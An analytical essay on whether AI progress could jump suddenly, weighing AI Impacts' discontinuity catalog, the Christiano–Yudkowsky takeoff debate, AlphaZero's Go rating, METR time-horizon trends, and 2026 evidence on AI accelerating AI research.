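The first step depends on which metric the forecaster has in mind. The page is about a jump near one particular event, so the low yearly rates are a better starting point than the share of trends that jumped at some time in their history. But AI has many metrics, so large jumps could be fairly common across the field even if they are rare for each metric. If a hundred independent metrics each had a 0.1% chance of a large jump in a given year, the chance that at least one jumped would be almost 10%.

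### Four ways AGI might be special

AI progress might jump if intelligence turns out to be one simple idea. Researchers could then find it in very few steps, and each step toward something so valuable should be enormous. Supporters point out that evolution found intelligence relatively quickly. Some also suspect that the mental moves needed for the board game Go are nearly all that a large class of intellectual work requires. AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things before, and jumps have still been rare. It would take the argument seriously if intelligence proved simple even compared with other inventions, and if simple inventions tended to cause jumps.

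This reply would be stronger with a count of simple inventions. The catalog's two big early cases don't help much, since both followed the discovery of a new physical phenomenon. Researchers may also already have the algorithm in deep learning, the training of large neural networks. The remaining work would then be mostly hardware and adjustment, which would usually bring steady progress.

Another argument is that steady technical progress can cross a *payoff threshold*, as when gradually improving boats become able to reach the next island. AI Impacts answered with an example about guns. Suppose a gun that fires at just over 500 meters a second is a hundred times as useful as one that fires at just under 500, and today's guns reach only 100. Manufacturers will then be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much on the faster gun. If they succeed, firing speed jumps, but value for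 money hardly changes because the faster gun is also much more expensive. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern, because their energy per kilogram jumped but their cost-effectiveness did not clearly jump.

This argument works only if people know where the threshold is and can get closer to it by spending more. Even then, it predicts smooth progress only in value for money. The speed of the gun still jumps, so the argument does little to reassure someone who worries more about what an AI system can do than about what it costs. AI Impacts called the argument theoretical and did not know how well the evidence supported it.

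A variant of this argument puts the threshold at human ability, since a machine could suddenly become far more valuable when it overtakes humans. AI Impacts thought this argument was weak too, because people vary a lot in skill and a machine will overtake them at different times in different tasks.

The third reason is that some metrics start from zero when a technology first appears. The first roller coaster, for example, raised the most joy ever caused by a roller coaster from zero to some positive amount. The first airplane did not fly far or fast, but it was 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build much narrower ones first. Perhaps AGI will also start high, on a metric more important than width. The catalog leaves out first appearances, so its base rate can't rule this out.

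AI Impacts replied that an important new ability should also cause a jump in some broader metric that people were already improving. For example, if AGI suddenly had a trait that could revolutionize the economy, the ability to turn resources into profit would jump as well. The first working transatlantic telegraph cable supports this reply, because its effect appeared in an older metric, the speed of messages across the ocean. But it also shows that the first version of something can start high on a metric people care about.

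The last reason is self-improvement. Technological progress comes mostly from human brains, which technology has done little to improve. AI could contribute to its own improvement, so each advance would make the next one easier and faster. AI Impacts noted that this would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the one before, but the result could look much like one. It replied that positive feedback loops are common and very rarely go fast enough and far enough to dominate everything else. It would reconsider if given a strong reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent loop, or if quantitative models pointed to very fast growth.

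### The two nuclear discontinuities

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has compared self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction. Adding uranium to a pile does little until the pile reaches critical mass, and then the reaction proceeds much faster than people assembled the pile. Similarly, researchers might add intelligence to an AI system with little effect until it can improve itself.

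Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, warned against connecting this analogy with the catalog's most extreme case, although both involve nuclear physics and abrupt change. The analogy is about what happens inside one pile, whereas the catalog's case is a jump in the history of explosives. Older explosives also worked by chain reactions, but the jump came from moving from chemical to nuclear energy, with no energy source in between. Grace saw no obvious equivalent in AI.

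She also considered whether critical mass could have caused the historical jump by making small, weak nuclear weapons impossible, but it can explain only a tiny part of the jump. Nobody knew that concentrating fissile uranium mattered until after the discovery of fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first detonation. Even if nuclear weapons had grown steadily stronger over those seven years, explosives would have made about a thousand years of progress every year.

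The size of the jump in explosives is no reason to think abrupt progress in AI is more likely. The self-improvement argument may still be right, but it needs separate evidence.

### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the choice of comparison

*Takeoff Speeds*, an essay by Christiano, gave his own account of fast and slow progress at about the same time as AI Impacts. He and Yudkowsky argued about it at length in September 2021. The label "slow" is a little misleading, because Christiano expected AI to transform the world within years. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled in one year. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

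Christiano's main argument is that a slightly worse AI system comes before an incredibly powerful one. If a company could train a system capable of taking over the world, another company could have spent half as much on a weaker system six months earlier and made huge profits. Investors would therefore develop the weaker systems first. Christiano expected big jumps mainly in neglected fields, where a large laboratory can suddenly outspend a lone programmer. An industry that is already spending billions has usually found most of the easy gains.

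Christiano wanted to compare AI with early computers, semiconductors, airplanes, cars, trains, solar panels, genome sequencing and "basically anything else". He thought Yudkowsky was comparing it with nuclear weapons, which Christiano regarded as the outer limit of what was plausible. Even nuclear weapons took years and tens of billions of dollars to develop, in a country responsible for about 35% of world spending on munitions.

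Yudkowsky thought the conclusion depended too much on the choice of comparison. People who like smooth graphs can find industries and metrics that produce them. World output is especially smooth because it adds up many activities, and bottlenecks in some of them hold back gains in others. He expected AI to have little effect on world output until AI could bypass the ordinary economy altogether. He therefore thought the smoothness of world output was weak evidence about any particular invention.

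His own examples were systems in which a small change in design had a large effect. The Wright brothers' prototypes did not fly 80% as well as the Flyer. A nuclear pile just below the critical point behaves completely differently from one just above it. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but less than a tenth of our impact on the world.

The chimpanzee example is probably the most relevant, since it involves intelligence. Christiano and AI Impacts both reply that evolution selected for survival and reproduction rather than for the things humans are good at, such as building technology. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so usefulness should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky accepted that the two processes differ, but thought the example still showed that a modest change to a brain can produce a very wide range of abilities. I think that is a fair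 point about what is possible, but we can't tell from one case how often such changes happen or whether AI developers would come across one suddenly.

Christiano's best complaint was that he kept asking what Yudkowsky's view implied about progress before the final leap, and got few answers he could bet on. A theory that permits both smooth and jumpy progress shouldn't get much credit when progress is jumpy. But Yudkowsky said he expected AGI to be different from past technologies, so he was not really relying on a base rate. He said that if AGI were just like coal or nuclear weapons, he would be no more worried about it than about them. A longer list of past technologies therefore could not settle their disagreement.

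Even if Christiano's argument is right, progress that seems smooth to specialists can seem abrupt to everyone else. A laboratory may improve a Go program step by step in private, while the public learns what it can do only when it beats a champion. Governments and companies that don't follow the underlying measurements would have to react as quickly as they would to a true discontinuity.

### AI's own record

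The 2020 investigation included two histories from AI: the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, and the error rate in ImageNet, a contest in labeling photographs, from 2010 to 2012. Neither contained a ten-year jump. The ImageNet result is weak evidence, because the contest had run only twice before AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning famous, won in 2012. The chess result is stronger evidence because that series is much longer.

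Go came closer. In 2018 AI Impacts had heard that AlphaZero, a successor to the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was a discontinuity, but had not investigated the claim. Christiano made a rough estimate during the debate with Yudkowsky. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. Go programs had previously gained about 200 points a year, so this was 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of the trend. Extra computing power explained at least two of those years, and ratings based on games between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate differences, but his best guess was still about ten years.

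That would put AlphaZero at the catalog's threshold for a moderate discontinuity. Yudkowsky worried that somebody had looked for a measure that made the result seem predictable in hindsight, though Christiano pointed out that his Go graph dated from 2014. Christiano attributed the result to DeepMind assigning a large team to Go, which few people had worked on before. If so, Go is a poor guide to fields where companies already spend heavily.

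### Why ten years is too long for a fast trend

A newer AI metric shows how large a jump the ten-year threshold can exclude when a trend is fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the *time horizon* in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is how long people typically take to do tasks that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours.

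At that pace, the horizon doubles about 33 times in ten years, which multiplies it by around ten billion. The table converts some smaller jumps into years of progress, using METR's doubling time and assuming 2,000 working hours in a year. These conversions are illustrations, and METR has not forecast any of the jumps.

| Sudden jump from 27 hours to | Growth | Doublings | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
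| one working month | 6 times | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| one working year | 74 times | 6.2 | 1.9 |
| a 40-year career | about 3,000 times | 11.5 | 3.5 |
| more than 100 million working years | about 10 billion times | 33 | 10 |

An overnight jump from AI models that can do three-day tasks to ones that can do year-long tasks would be astonishing and matter a great deal to employers and governments, yet it would not qualify as even a moderate discontinuity in the catalog. The ten-year threshold is sensible for ship size or the strength of explosives, but on a trend this fast it excludes almost every jump that matters. Anyone tracking AI would do better to set the threshold by whether a jump takes away the months people need to prepare.

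Changes of pace are just as hard to detect this way. METR's earlier estimate was one doubling every seven months. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and expected it to slow again in 2026 or 2027. The November figure still works out at about tenfold. This is a clear break in the trend, but each year at the new pace puts the horizon less than one more year ahead of the old trend. Getting ten years ahead would take more than ten years, and under AI Impacts' method the faster trend would probably have become the baseline long before then.

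The break does not seem to come from poor measurement of how long tasks take people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the trend.

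These tasks may not resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a serious objection to reading the horizon as a description of office work, but at METR's doubling time, a factor of 33 or 41 is only about a year and a half of progress. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. That result matters more here because it concerns the trend as well as the level.

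### AI that speeds up AI research

A feedback loop could produce very fast growth without a discontinuity in the catalog's sense. Christiano described a simplified case in which AI output doubles once a year until AI takes over the research, and the following doublings take six months, three months and so on. If the times kept halving, all the later doublings together would fit inside a single year. But output would have to double 11 times, or grow about 2,000-fold, before it was ten years ahead of the old trend, and no single step would look like a jump.

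AI companies now publish some evidence on whether such a loop has started. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that the agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models), and that OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development.

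A success rate on tasks does not directly measure the rate of progress. If such tasks made up all of a researcher's work, and delegating them and checking the results took no time, agents that completed 46% of them would let the researcher finish the same work at most 1.85 times as fast. The real speedup could be much lower because checking takes time and many experiments have to wait for computing power. It could also be higher if agents run useful experiments that nobody would otherwise have tried.

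Google DeepMind looked more directly at its rate of progress and found no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company credited this to more computing power and organizational investment.

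In an interview the next month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). This is hard to reconcile with the October report unless something changed quickly or he was using the term loosely to mean any substantial help from AI. I give the October report more weight because it measured the rate of progress, though Kavukcuoglu may have seen newer results.

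The clearest sign of acceleration comes from Anthropic, which METR examined in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thought AI had probably caused much of the gain but had no decisive evidence of this. More broadly, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times.

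This makes AI Impacts' 2018 reply about feedback loops less reassuring, because there is now a measured acceleration that such a loop could explain. It is much less clear that the loop will persist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, and suggests that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes AI's help will keep growing as fast as it has, and about a year of faster progress at one company is not much evidence for that.
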